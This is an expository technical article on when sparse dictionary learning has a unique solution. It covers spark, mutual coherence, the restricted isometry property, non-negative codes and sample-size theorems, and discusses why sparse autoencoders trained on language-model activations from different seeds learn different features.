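# When sparse dictionary learning has a unique answer, and why sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree

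## What is sparse dictionary learning, and what counts as getting the same answer twice?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for finding the recurring parts that make up a collection of data. The data are vectors, which might represent patches of photographs, snippets of sound, or the internal activity of a neural network. The method learns a set of directions, called the dictionary, and represents each vector as a combination of only a few of them. Since about 2023, researchers who study language models have used one variant, the sparse autoencoder, to search for human-readable concepts inside those models. They want the concepts to reflect the language model rather than one particular training run of the autoencoder. To know whether they do, we need to know when data admit only one sparse dictionary and when training will find it.

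### The model and its origin

The model is x = Az, where x is a data vector with d entries and A is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column of A is a unit-length vector called an atom. The vector z is the code of x. It has m coefficients, at most k of them nonzero, which makes it k-sparse. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form the support of the code. Real data fit the equation only approximately.

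Given many examples of x, the learner must find both A and the code z for each example. Usually m is larger than d, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. Linear algebra alone cannot recover z from x when A is overcomplete, because infinitely many codes give the same x. Only the requirement that z have few nonzero entries can single one out.

The model entered neuroscience in 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set suffice for any one natural image, and they minimised a cost with two terms:

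‖x − Az‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity that spreads over many coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. For S they tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), with similar results. For each image patch they solved for the code with the dictionary held fixed, then took a small gradient step on the dictionary to reduce the sum of the two terms. After about 400,000 presentations of 16-by-16-pixel patches, a random starting dictionary of 192 atoms had become a set of localised, oriented edge detectors at several scales. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, does not produce such detectors from these patches.

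A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on uniqueness. Olshausen and Field made artificial images from known components, started the algorithm from random dictionaries, and recovered the components. A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined the overcomplete case more closely in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each piece of text at each layer as a vector of numbers, called its activation. Single entries of that vector seldom match single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which a network uses an overcomplete set of directions to represent more features than it has neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues,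 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). If that is what happens, and if few features are active at once, activations follow x = Az and dictionary learning is the natural tool.

Classical dictionary learning solves a fresh optimisation problem for the code of every data vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the code in one pass through a small network instead:

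z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), and then x̂ = Az + b

W is the encoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder matrix A is the dictionary. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent and has two directions. Its row of W determines when it is active, and its atom is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over the data, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This L1 penalty is Olshausen and Field's cost with S(z) = |z|.

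The penalty approximates a count of the nonzero coefficients, but it also shrinks every active coefficient toward zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. They scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

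Bricken and colleagues call the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They chose it partly because it can handle very large data sets (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because they feared that a stronger solver might extract directions that the language model itself cannot access. However, a single encoder pass can miss the best code for a given dictionary, and the resulting loss is called the amortization gap. The encoder also affects which atoms the SAE learns because, as Dorrell (2026) observes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, it constrains the solution in a way that the ideal problem does not.

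### What no method can recover

Some features of a dictionary leave no trace in the data. Let P be any matrix that reorders coefficients and D any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, point to the identity

x = Az = (A D⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P D z)

The right-hand side contains a new dictionary and a new code. The atoms are in a different order and have different lengths and perhaps opposite signs, but the new coefficients offset these changes exactly, and the number of nonzero coefficients is the same. We therefore cannot choose between the two versions from the data, however much we have.

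Fixing atoms at unit length removes the ambiguity of scale. In SAE training, it also stops the optimiser from reducing the L1 penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The sign of an atom is still ambiguous wherever coefficients can be negative. A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, so it cannot reverse an atom and compensate in the code. As a side effect, trained SAEs often have two nearly opposite atoms where one atom with a signed coefficient would be enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, count this among the obstacles to stability. The order of atoms is arbitrary in every variant, so latent 17 of one run may be latent 90,412 of the next.

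A dictionary is identifiable when the data determine everything about it except the order, scale and sign of its columns. Identifiability depends heavily on the codes, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

### Two atoms in the plane

Take the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and suppose first that the codes are dense: both coefficients are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the data is then

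p(x) = (1/2π) exp(−‖x‖²/2)

which depends only on the distance of x from the origin. The data form a round cloud. Now turn the dictionary through any angle with a rotation matrix R. Since x = Az = (AR)(Rᵀz), the turned dictionary AR reproduces every point exactly, and its codes Rᵀz are again pairs of independent standard Gaussians. An L1 penalty does not break the tie either, because the average of |z₁| + |z₂| is 2√(2/π), about 1.60, at every angle. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use this symmetry to explain why their method, which looks for statistically independent components, fails on Gaussian ones. More data would only show more clearly that the cloud is round.

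If the codes are instead 1-sparse, every data point is a multiple of a₁ or of a₂, so the data lie on two lines through the origin. If we rotate the dictionary by 30 degrees, the point (1, 0) needs two nonzero coefficients instead of one, with magnitudes of about 0.87 and 0.5, and the L1 norm of its code rises from 1 to about 1.37. Only atoms that lie along the two lines give every point a 1-sparse code.

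The atoms need not be perpendicular, and there can be more atoms than dimensions. For example, three lines in the plane determine three atoms just as well. Hillar and Sommer prove the k = 1 case as follows. Suppose the data contain one nonzero multiple of each atom of A, no two atoms of A are parallel, and another dictionary B, also with m atoms, explains the same data with 1-sparse codes. Then each atom of A is a multiple of some atom of B. Two atoms of A cannot be multiples of the same atom of B, since they would then be parallel. The atoms of A and B therefore match one to one, so B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled.

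If k = 2 in the plane, however, the guarantee no longer holds, because any two non-parallel atoms can be combined to produce every point. Sparsity constrains the dictionary only when k is small compared with d.

### Unique dictionaries, unique codes, and runs that agree

Knowing the dictionary does not always determine the codes. For example, if three unit-length atoms lie in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle atom a₂ equals the sum of the outer two, so the point a₂ has both the code (0, 1, 0) and the code (1, 0, 1). Both codes satisfy a sparsity limit of k = 2, so even someone who knew A exactly could not tell which atoms had produced the point. Ruling out such cases requires a condition on how the atoms relate to one another, such as a bound on their spark or mutual coherence. SAEs have the same problem. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two different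 encoders reconstruct the data equally well while selecting different supports.

Agreement between runs is a property of the training procedure, unlike uniqueness, which is a property of the data and the model. Anyone with enough computing power can measure it. Because the order of atoms is arbitrary, researchers first pair the atoms of one run with those of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs, so a score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical up to order, scale and sign. Nelson and colleagues use a stricter standard, in which the reordering that aligns the dictionaries must also align the codes to within a small error.

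Song and colleagues also use the same formula to compare a learned dictionary with the true one, A. This comparison measures recovery and is possible only with synthetic data, where the experimenter has built A. Two runs that both recover A must also agree with each other. If each run places an atom within 5 degrees of the truth, their versions of it lie within 10 degrees of each other. So if two runs disagree badly, at least one has failed to recover A.

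A method can give the same answer every time and still miss the directions along which the data lie. For example, when data are spread equally along two lines at 0 and 60 degrees, principal component analysis always returns directions at 30 and 120 degrees, which match neither line.

For a language model, nobody even knows whether a true dictionary exists. Bricken and colleagues explicitly left open whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A larger dictionary does not settle the question, because extra width supplies candidate directions without establishing that they are the model's own (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Agreement between runs is a weaker test than recovering a true dictionary, but it is the one researchers can carry out on real activations.

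### Why two runs might differ

SAEs often do poorly on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. SAEs from two different seeds shared just 30% of their latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists identifiability among the concerns about SAEs. There are three possible reasons for such a result, and they call for different remedies.

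One reason runs can disagree is that several dictionaries are equally good. In the pure case, the round Gaussian cloud, the objective has a whole family of best solutions, and the seed determines which one a run finds. Only a different objective or a further assumption about the codes could make the runs agree; a better optimiser or more data would not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) favour this kind of explanation for much of the disagreement. In their experiments, the atoms that fail to reappear in other runs still span much the same subspace from run to run, as if each run described that subspace with different axes.

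Another possibility is that a best dictionary exists but training stops at a worse one, which depends on the starting point. Consider 1-sparse data spread equally over three lines at 0, 80 and 100 degrees. Suppose the initial atoms lie at 0, 5 and 90 degrees, and the algorithm alternates between fitting codes and fitting atoms. The codes use the atom at 90 degrees for both steep lines, and it is already the best single direction for them. They use the atom at 0 degrees for the flat line and never use the one at 5 degrees, so it never moves. The algorithm is stuck with an error of 3% of the squared length for points on the two steep lines, although a perfect dictionary exists and a better start would have found it. Paulo and Belrose blame local optima of this general sort. Equal losses in two runs would not refute their explanation, since both runs can be stuck at equally poor solutions.

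Runs can also disagree because the sample is too small. If the sample from the two-line example contains no point on the second line, the second atom stays wherever the seed put it, so two runs on the same sample will disagree even though the full distribution allows only one dictionary. From the sample alone, this looks the same as a tie between equally good dictionaries, but more data would resolve the disagreement.

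It is hard to say how much data would be enough. Hillar and Sommer show that if k-sparse codes are unique for the true dictionary, k + 1 random codes on every possible support suffice. That comes to 2,240 vectors for 16 atoms and k = 3, and roughly 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms and k = 40, a modest size for an SAE. This guarantee can therefore never apply to SAEs, but they may still have enough data, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

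## When does a known dictionary give each input only one sparse code?

The sample-size guarantee of Hillar and Sommer assumes that k-sparse codes are unique for the true dictionary A. Suppose we know A and a vector x = Az, and want to recover the k-sparse code z. Signal-processing researchers settled much of this problem in the 2000s, and *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the results. Whether z is unique depends on how the atoms relate to one another, and different measures of that relation give very different limits on k. Our example throughout is a dictionary of m = 4096 atoms in d = 768 dimensions. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has activations of that width, and 4096 latents would make a small SAE.

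### Spark

The spark of A is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, adds up to the zero vector. Two parallel atoms give a spark of 2. The three atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have a spark of 3, since no two are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

If k is less than half the spark, no data vector has two different k-sparse codes. Suppose that Az = Az′ for two different k-sparse codes z and z′. Then A(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so A contains a dependent set of at most 2k atoms. The spark of A is then at most 2k, which contradicts the assumption that k is less than half the spark.

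The limit cannot be raised. In a smallest dependent set of atoms, some combination of all the atoms equals zero. Moving about half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two sparse codes for the same vector. In the three-atom example, this gives the earlier ambiguity, a₂ = a₁ + a₃, so codes are unique only for k = 1.

The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Almost every matrix reaches this maximum. A set of d atoms is dependent only if the determinant of the square matrix they form is zero. The determinant is a nonzero polynomial in the entries, so it vanishes only on a set of matrices with zero volume. There are finitely many sets of d atoms, so the matrices in which at least one of these sets is dependent also have zero volume in total. A matrix whose entries are independent continuous random numbers therefore has spark d + 1 with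 probability one. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011), in *Full Spark Frames*, call matrices with spark d + 1 full spark.

In our case the generic spark is 769, so k-sparse codes are unique for every k up to 384. If x has a 40-sparse code, any other code for x has at least 769 − 40 = 729 nonzero coefficients.

However, this uniqueness may not survive small errors in the data. A dictionary with two identical atoms becomes full spark after an arbitrarily small random change to its entries, but the two atoms remain just as hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose two atoms lie 0.01 radians apart, a little over half a degree. Using one instead of the other, with coefficient 1, changes the data vector by only 0.01, so a one percent error in x is enough to swap them. The problem gets worse as k approaches the limit. At k = 384, the difference between two codes can involve 768 atoms, and a random 768-by-768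 matrix typically shrinks some unit-length vector to a length of the order of 1/768. Two codes can then be one unit apart while their data vectors differ by about a thousandth. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, start from the premise that finding sparse codes is in general unstable under noise.

The spark is also hard to compute. Checking directly that our dictionary is full spark would mean testing more than 10⁸⁵⁶ sets of atoms, one for each way to choose 768 atoms out of 4096. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the spark of every matrix unless P = NP. The proof turns a graph into a matrix with one column per edge, built so that the graph contains q mutually connected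 vertices exactly when the matrix has a minimal dependent set of q(q − 1)/2 columns. A fast method for the spark could therefore also detect such groups of vertices, which is an NP-complete problem.

### Mutual coherence

The mutual coherence of a dictionary is much easier to obtain. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms:

μ = max |aᵢᵀaⱼ| over all i ≠ j

For 4096 atoms this takes about 8.4 million inner products, which a computer finishes almost at once.

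A low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose that p atoms are dependent, with c₁a₁ + … + cₚaₚ = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of this equation with a₁ gives

c₁ = −(c₂ a₂ᵀa₁ + … + cₚ aₚᵀa₁)

Each of the p − 1 terms on the right has size at most μ|c₁|. So |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|, and hence p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique whenever

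k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Donoho and Elad published this guarantee in 2003. Bruckstein and colleagues show that the same inequality ensures that two practical methods find the code. Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among all those that reproduce x exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the atom that best fits what is left of x, then refits all the coefficients.

How low can the coherence go? When m is larger than d the atoms cannot all be perpendicular, and the Welch bound gives the least coherence they could have:

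μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, derive the bound from the matrix of all inner products, G = AᵀA. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. The atoms are d-dimensional vectors, so at most d of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and their squares must add up to at least m²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of G, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². The diagonal entries contribute m, and each of the m(m − 1) other entries contributes at most μ². Rearranging m + m(m − 1)μ² ≥ m²/d gives the bound.

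For d = 768 and m = 4096, the Welch bound implies that the coherence μ is at least 0.0325. A dictionary that attained this bound would have every pair of atoms at the same angle, about 88.1 degrees. Even then, (1 + 1/μ)/2 is only 15.9, so the coherence condition guarantees a unique sparse code only up to k = 15, while the spark condition guarantees one up to k = 384 for a generic dictionary.

Real dictionaries will usually have higher coherence than the Welch bound. Strohmer and Heath point out that for some combinations of m and d, no arrangement attains it. For five vectors in three dimensions, the bound is 1/√6, or about 0.41, but the best arrangement has a coherence of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Random atoms are much further from the bound. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of 0.036, close to the bound, but the largest among 8.4 million pairs is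 about 0.19. The guarantee then covers only k up to 3. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that atoms in released SAE decoders interfere more on average than atoms in random dictionaries of the same shape.

Adding atoms hardly changes the best case. As m grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, which still allows k = 14 in 768 dimensions. The guaranteed k grows only as the square root of d, so doubling k takes about four times as many dimensions, whereas the generic spark limit grows in proportion to d.

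Much of the gap arises because the proof covers a worst case in which every pair of atoms is as close as the closest pair and all their overlaps add up with the same sign. In most dictionaries, few pairs come near the maximum, and overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. Bruckstein and colleagues tested how much this matters with a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark was 101, so codes were unique up to k = 50, but its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. They generated 100 codes for each value of k, with random supports and Gaussian coefficients. Both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the true codes up to k = 26. A dictionary that fails the coherence test may therefore still have unique, recoverable codes for nearly all the inputs it is used on.

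### The restricted isometry property

Spark tells us whether two sparse codes can produce exactly the same data. With noisy data we need to know whether they can produce nearly the same data, and the restricted isometry property (RIP) addresses that. A dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant δₛ if

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every s-sparse code z. In words, A nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. To compare two k-sparse codes we need order s = 2k, because their difference can have 2k nonzero entries.

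Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, give a short argument for why this controls noise. Suppose we observe y = Az + e, where z is k-sparse and the noise e has length at most ε. Let ẑ be the sparsest code whose reconstruction lies within ε of y. The true code also meets that requirement, so ẑ has at most k nonzero entries. Both Az and Aẑ lie within ε of y, so they lie within 2ε of each other. The left-hand side of the RIP then gives

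‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

For example, if δ₂ₖ is 0.5, the error in the code is at most 2.83 times the noise. With no noise, the two codes must be equal whenever δ₂ₖ is below 1, so the code is unique and the spark is above 2k.

The coherence guarantee is a special case. Overlaps among 2k atoms can change the squared length of a code by at most a fraction (2k − 1)μ, so δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)μ. At the Welch bound in our example, this limits the error to 2.4 times the noise for k = 5 and 8.4 times for k = 15. At k = 16 the limit on δ₂ₖ exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

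For random dictionaries, we can get a better bound than by adding up worst-case overlaps. Let the entries of A be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and fix one code z of unit length. Then ‖Az‖² is an average of d independent random numbers with mean 1, and the chance that it differs from 1 by more than δ shrinks exponentially as d grows. The RIP requires ‖Az‖² to be within δ of 1 for all unit-length 2k-sparse codes at once. There are at most (em/2k)²ᵏ ways to choose 2k atoms from m, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For each choice, it is enough to check a finite grid of codes, whose size is also exponential in k. The logarithm of the total number of cases is therefore of order k log(m/k), and once d exceeds a large enough multiple of that, the chance that any case fails is tiny. This argument gives the classical result that d of order k log(m/k) is enough to make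 every k-sparse code recoverable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) applies this result to language models.

Up to the logarithm, k can now grow in proportion to d, as with spark, and the codes are also stable. But the formula leaves the constant multiple unspecified, and it matters a great deal at a fixed size. Our 768 dimensions would be enough for k = 104 if d had to be at least 2k log(m/k), but only for k = 13 if the 2 were a 10. The requirement on δ can also be strict. By one well-known theorem, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In 768 dimensions, an ordinary set of 2k random atoms breaks that limit at around k = 15, and the RIP has to hold for the worst set. Later theorems allow a larger δ, which raises this k but leaves it far below 384.

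Nobody can check the RIP directly for a large dictionary either. For k = 40, the check covers every set of 80 atoms, and 4096 atoms form more than 10¹⁶⁹ such sets. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the best constant is NP-hard. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) proves that confirming a proposed constant is also NP-hard, by reduction from spark. If we scale a matrix of whole numbers suitably and set δ extremely close to 1, the RIP of order s holds exactly when the spark exceeds s. Refuting a proposed constant can be easy, since two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9 force δ₂ₖ to be at least 0.9. Confirming one for a trained dictionary is harder, because training does not draw the atoms at random, so the probabilistic argument does not apply.

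An SAE may fail to find even a unique and stable code, because its encoder does not run basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues prove that if each coefficient has to come from a single inner product with x, then d must grow almost as fast as k². A d of order k² log m is enough, because random atoms then have coherence below ε/k for a fixed ε. If the coefficients have size at most 1, the other active atoms therefore change each inner product by less than ε in total. Adding a bias and an activation function after the inner product does not improve the scaling much, so this limit is one source of the amortization gap.

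### What changes when codes are non-negative

All of these conditions allow coefficients of either sign, but a ReLU SAE has only non-negative ones. This difference matters most when a dictionary contains both an atom a and its opposite, −a. The two add up to zero, so the spark is 2. The coherence is 1, the largest possible value, as *Grassmannian Fusion Frames* (2010) illustrates with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With these values, neither the spark guarantee nor the coherence guarantee applies, even for k = 1.

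If a dictionary contains both a and −a, signed coefficients allow two one-atom codes for 2a, which are 2 times a and −2 times −a. With non-negative coefficients, every code for 2a on these two atoms has the form (2 + t, t), where t ≥ 0 is the amount of each atom that cancels against the other. If the two atoms are never active together, then t = 0 and the code is unique. An L1 penalty favours this code because the L1 norm of (2 + t, t) is 2 + 2t, which is smallest at t = 0. In a TopK SAE, activating both atoms would use two of the k places where one is enough.

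If z and z′ are different non-negative codes for the same x, subtracting them as before gives a linear dependence among the atoms. Its positive coefficients lie in the support of z and its negative ones in the support of z′. Two different k-sparse non-negative codes can therefore represent the same input only if some dependence has at most k positive and at most k negative coefficients. Spark doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients, so the spark condition can fail even when every k-sparse non-negative code is unique.

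For a larger example, suppose the 4096 atoms of our dictionary are 2048 generic directions and their opposites. If two opposite atoms are never active together, each non-negative code corresponds to exactly one signed code on the 2048 directions, where a negative coefficient represents the opposite atom. We can then apply the usual conditions to the dictionary of 2048 directions. Its generic spark is 769, so codes are unique up to k = 384, as before. Its Welch bound is 0.0285, so a coherence guarantee could reach at most k = 18.

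Requiring non-negative codes does not make the code unique when the dictionary contains duplicate atoms. If a appears twice, the codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all produce 2a, and the first two are equally sparse. Non-negativity also doesn't help when a₂ = a₁ + a₃, because both codes were already non-negative. Reconstruction error can't distinguish the codes in either case, since they all reproduce the data perfectly. Giryes and Elad found a similar result in an experiment with 2000 atoms in 1000 dimensions, where half of the atoms were combinations of three others. From random linear measurements of the data, L1 minimisation almost always failed to recover the true code but usually recovered the data vector exactly.

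## When can data be explained by only one sparse dictionary?

Even if every data vector has a unique k-sparse code in a dictionary A, some other dictionary B might explain the same data equally well with its own k-sparse codes. An early theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives conditions that rule this out. The theorem requires k to be less than half the spark of A. It also requires at least k + 1 data vectors for every possible support, meaning every choice of k atoms from the dictionary's m. There are C(m,k) supports, so the data must contain at least (k + 1)·C(m,k) vectors. To exclude degenerate data, the theorem also requires that any k + 1 vectors with the same support span k dimensions, and that any k + 1 vectors that do not all have the same support span k + 1.

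The theorem requires B and its codes to meet the same conditions, but a learning algorithm may return a dictionary that does not. Cohen and Gillis (2018) also object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that the ban on special positions comes close to assuming uniqueness.

Hillar and Sommer dropped every requirement on B except that it has m atoms and k-sparse codes. They prove that there is a set of k·C(m,k)² codes z such that, for every dictionary A whose spark is greater than 2k, the vectors Az have only one k-sparse explanation, up to the order, scale and sign of the atoms. The set contains k·C(m,k) codes for each support, and any k codes with the same support are linearly independent.

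### From subspaces to atoms

The proof is easiest to see with three perpendicular atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ in three dimensions and k = 2. There are three supports, and the data vectors for each one lie in a plane through the origin. The theorem requires six vectors in each plane.

Suppose B also has three atoms and gives every data vector a 2-sparse code. Its atoms form only three pairs, so at least two of the six vectors in the plane of a₁ and a₂ must use the same pair. Those two vectors are not parallel, so they span the plane, and the pair of atoms from B must span it too. By the same reasoning, another pair from B spans the plane of a₁ and a₃. Since B has only three atoms, these two pairs share exactly one. That atom lies in both planes, which meet only along the line through a₁, so it is a multiple of a₁. Repeating the argument for a₂ and a₃ shows that B is A with its atoms reordered and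 rescaled.

For larger k, the data determine k-dimensional subspaces instead of planes, and intersecting them again isolates the atoms. A vector that lies in the subspaces of two supports has a k-sparse code on each. The spark condition makes k-sparse codes unique, so the two codes are the same and use only atoms that belong to both supports. If two supports share k − 1 atoms, their subspaces therefore intersect in exactly the span of those atoms. Hillar and Sommer repeat this step until only lines remain, one for each atom.

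### How much data is enough?

For m = 16 and k = 3 there are 560 supports, so the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. For m = 4096 and k = 40 there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, so it requires about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes.

With random coefficients, k + 1 codes per support are enough. With probability one, k + 1 of the data vectors are linearly dependent only if they all have the same support in A. Any k + 1 vectors with the same support in B are dependent, because they lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so they must also share a support in A. Each support of A has only k + 1 vectors, so no support of B can have more than k + 1. There are (k + 1)·C(m,k) vectors and only C(m,k) supports, so each support of B must have exactly k + 1 vectors, all from one support of A. If the supports are random as well, Hillar and Sommer estimate that (k + 1)·C(m,k)/β vectors keep the probability of failure below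 β. In the small case, that is 44,800 vectors to keep the probability of failure below 5 percent.

The first count is so large because the proof has to allow for a dictionary B that spreads the data from each subspace as evenly as possible over all of B's supports. It is hard for any real B to do that and still fit the data, so the count may be far higher than necessary.

Cohen and Gillis give an example in which uniqueness depends on the position of the data points, not just their number. Two random dictionaries each have three atoms in three dimensions, and k = 2. Each dictionary defines three planes, and the planes of the first meet the planes of the second in nine lines. If the data consist of one vector on each line, every vector has a 2-sparse code in both dictionaries, so the data do not determine which dictionary produced them. Nine vectors with random coefficients, three in each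 plane of one dictionary, would have been enough to determine it with probability one. Adding a tenth vector in general position on any plane of the first dictionary also rules out the second dictionary. That plane then contains four data vectors, but each of the second dictionary's three planes meets it in a line that holds at most one of them, so the second dictionary cannot give all four a 2-sparse code.

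Counting unknowns and equations gives a rough lower limit on the number of data vectors needed to determine a unique dictionary. A dictionary of m unit-length atoms in d dimensions has m(d − 1) free parameters. Requiring a data vector to lie in the span of k particular atoms imposes d − k equations. With fewer than m(d − 1)/(d − k) vectors, we can normally vary the dictionary continuously and still fit all the data. For 4096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40, this limit is only 4,316 vectors.

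The true requirement is between 4,316 samples and the roughly 10⁹⁸ guaranteed to suffice for random codes, but nobody has proved where. Some evidence suggests that it is far below the guarantees. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) replaced the worst-case step in their version of the proof with a probabilistic one. In simulations of small cases, the probability of success approached one once the sample size exceeded a small fraction of the number guaranteed to suffice.

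### Which combinations of atoms must occur?

Hillar and Sommer's proof uses every possible support, but most of them are unnecessary. Garfinkle and Hillar require only that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. They call this the singleton intersection property. It is a precise form of richness of supports, which requires atoms to occur in enough different combinations to be told apart.

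For example, we can arrange 16 atoms in a four-by-four grid and use the four rows and four columns as the supports. Each atom is the only one its row and column share, so intersecting the subspaces spanned by that row and column isolates it. These eight supports are enough, out of 1,820 possible supports of size four. For other values of k, we can arrange the atoms in a circle and use every set of k consecutive atoms, which gives m supports.

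Even with fewer supports, the sample may have to be large. Garfinkle and Hillar need more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) vectors on each support, because B might use any of its own supports. With the circular arrangement, the total is m(k − 1)·C(m,k) + m, which is 17,936 vectors for 16 atoms and k = 3, but about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ for 4,096 atoms and k = 40. We would need far fewer if we could also limit the supports that B uses. With a limit of 4,096 supports, for instance, the same argument would need about 650 million vectors in the larger case, fewer than the 8 billion on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE. But it is hard to justify such a limit for a dictionary we have not seen.

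Without richness, extra data may not help. Suppose k = 2 and two perpendicular atoms, a₁ and a₂, always occur together, with coefficients that vary independently. The data vectors fill the plane of a₁ and a₂, so any two non-parallel directions in that plane can serve as atoms, as in the earlier planar example with k = 2. For example, we can replace a₁ and a₂ with b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2. The vector 3a₁ + a₂ then becomes 2√2 b₁ + √2 b₂, which still has two nonzero coefficients. To isolate a₁, we need data in which it occurs without a₂, such as vectors that combine a₁ with a third atom.

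Requiring non-negative coefficients does not restore uniqueness here. The data then fill only the quarter-plane between a₁ and a₂, but a wider pair of atoms can still cover it. If b₁ points along 2a₁ − a₂ and b₂ along 2a₂ − a₁, every vector z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ equals

((2z₁ + z₂)/3)(2a₁ − a₂) + ((z₁ + 2z₂)/3)(2a₂ − a₁)

and both coefficients are non-negative whenever z₁ and z₂ are. An L1 penalty would distinguish these two dictionaries. With unit-length atoms, the code of 3a₁ + a₂ has an L1 norm of 4 in the original dictionary and about 8.9 in the wider one. A limit on the number of nonzero coefficients treats them as equal.

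If two atoms only ever appear together and in a fixed ratio, their combined contributions lie on a single line, so one atom along that line can replace both.

Limiting the supports can also make a dictionary identifiable when it fails the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms, where a₁ to a₅ are perpendicular to each other and a₆ is parallel to a₁ + a₃ + a₅. The atoms a₁, a₃, a₅ and a₆ are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and some vectors have two different 2-sparse codes. However, if the only supports are neighbouring pairs in the circular order 1 to 6, no two supports together contain all four dependent atoms. The ambiguous combinations then never occur in the data, and the dictionary is identifiable.

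### Noise and surplus atoms

Real data never fit a dictionary exactly, and nobody knows the right number of atoms in advance. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers both problems. Suppose B reproduces every vector Az to within a distance ε using k-sparse codes. If ε is small enough, B must have at least m atoms. If it has exactly m, every atom of A lies within C₁ε of a suitably rescaled atom of B, where C₁ is a constant that depends on A and the codes. The error in the codes also grows roughly in proportion to ε.

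For k = 1, if a data vector is c times an atom a, and B reproduces it to within ε, then dividing by c shows that a lies within ε/|c| of a multiple of an atom of B. With a coefficient of 0.5 and an error of 0.01, a is within 0.02 of such a multiple. For larger k, the constant also depends on the angles between subspaces. If two planes meet at a shallow angle, tilting one slightly can turn their line of intersection a long way, so a small error in the data can produce a large error in an atom.

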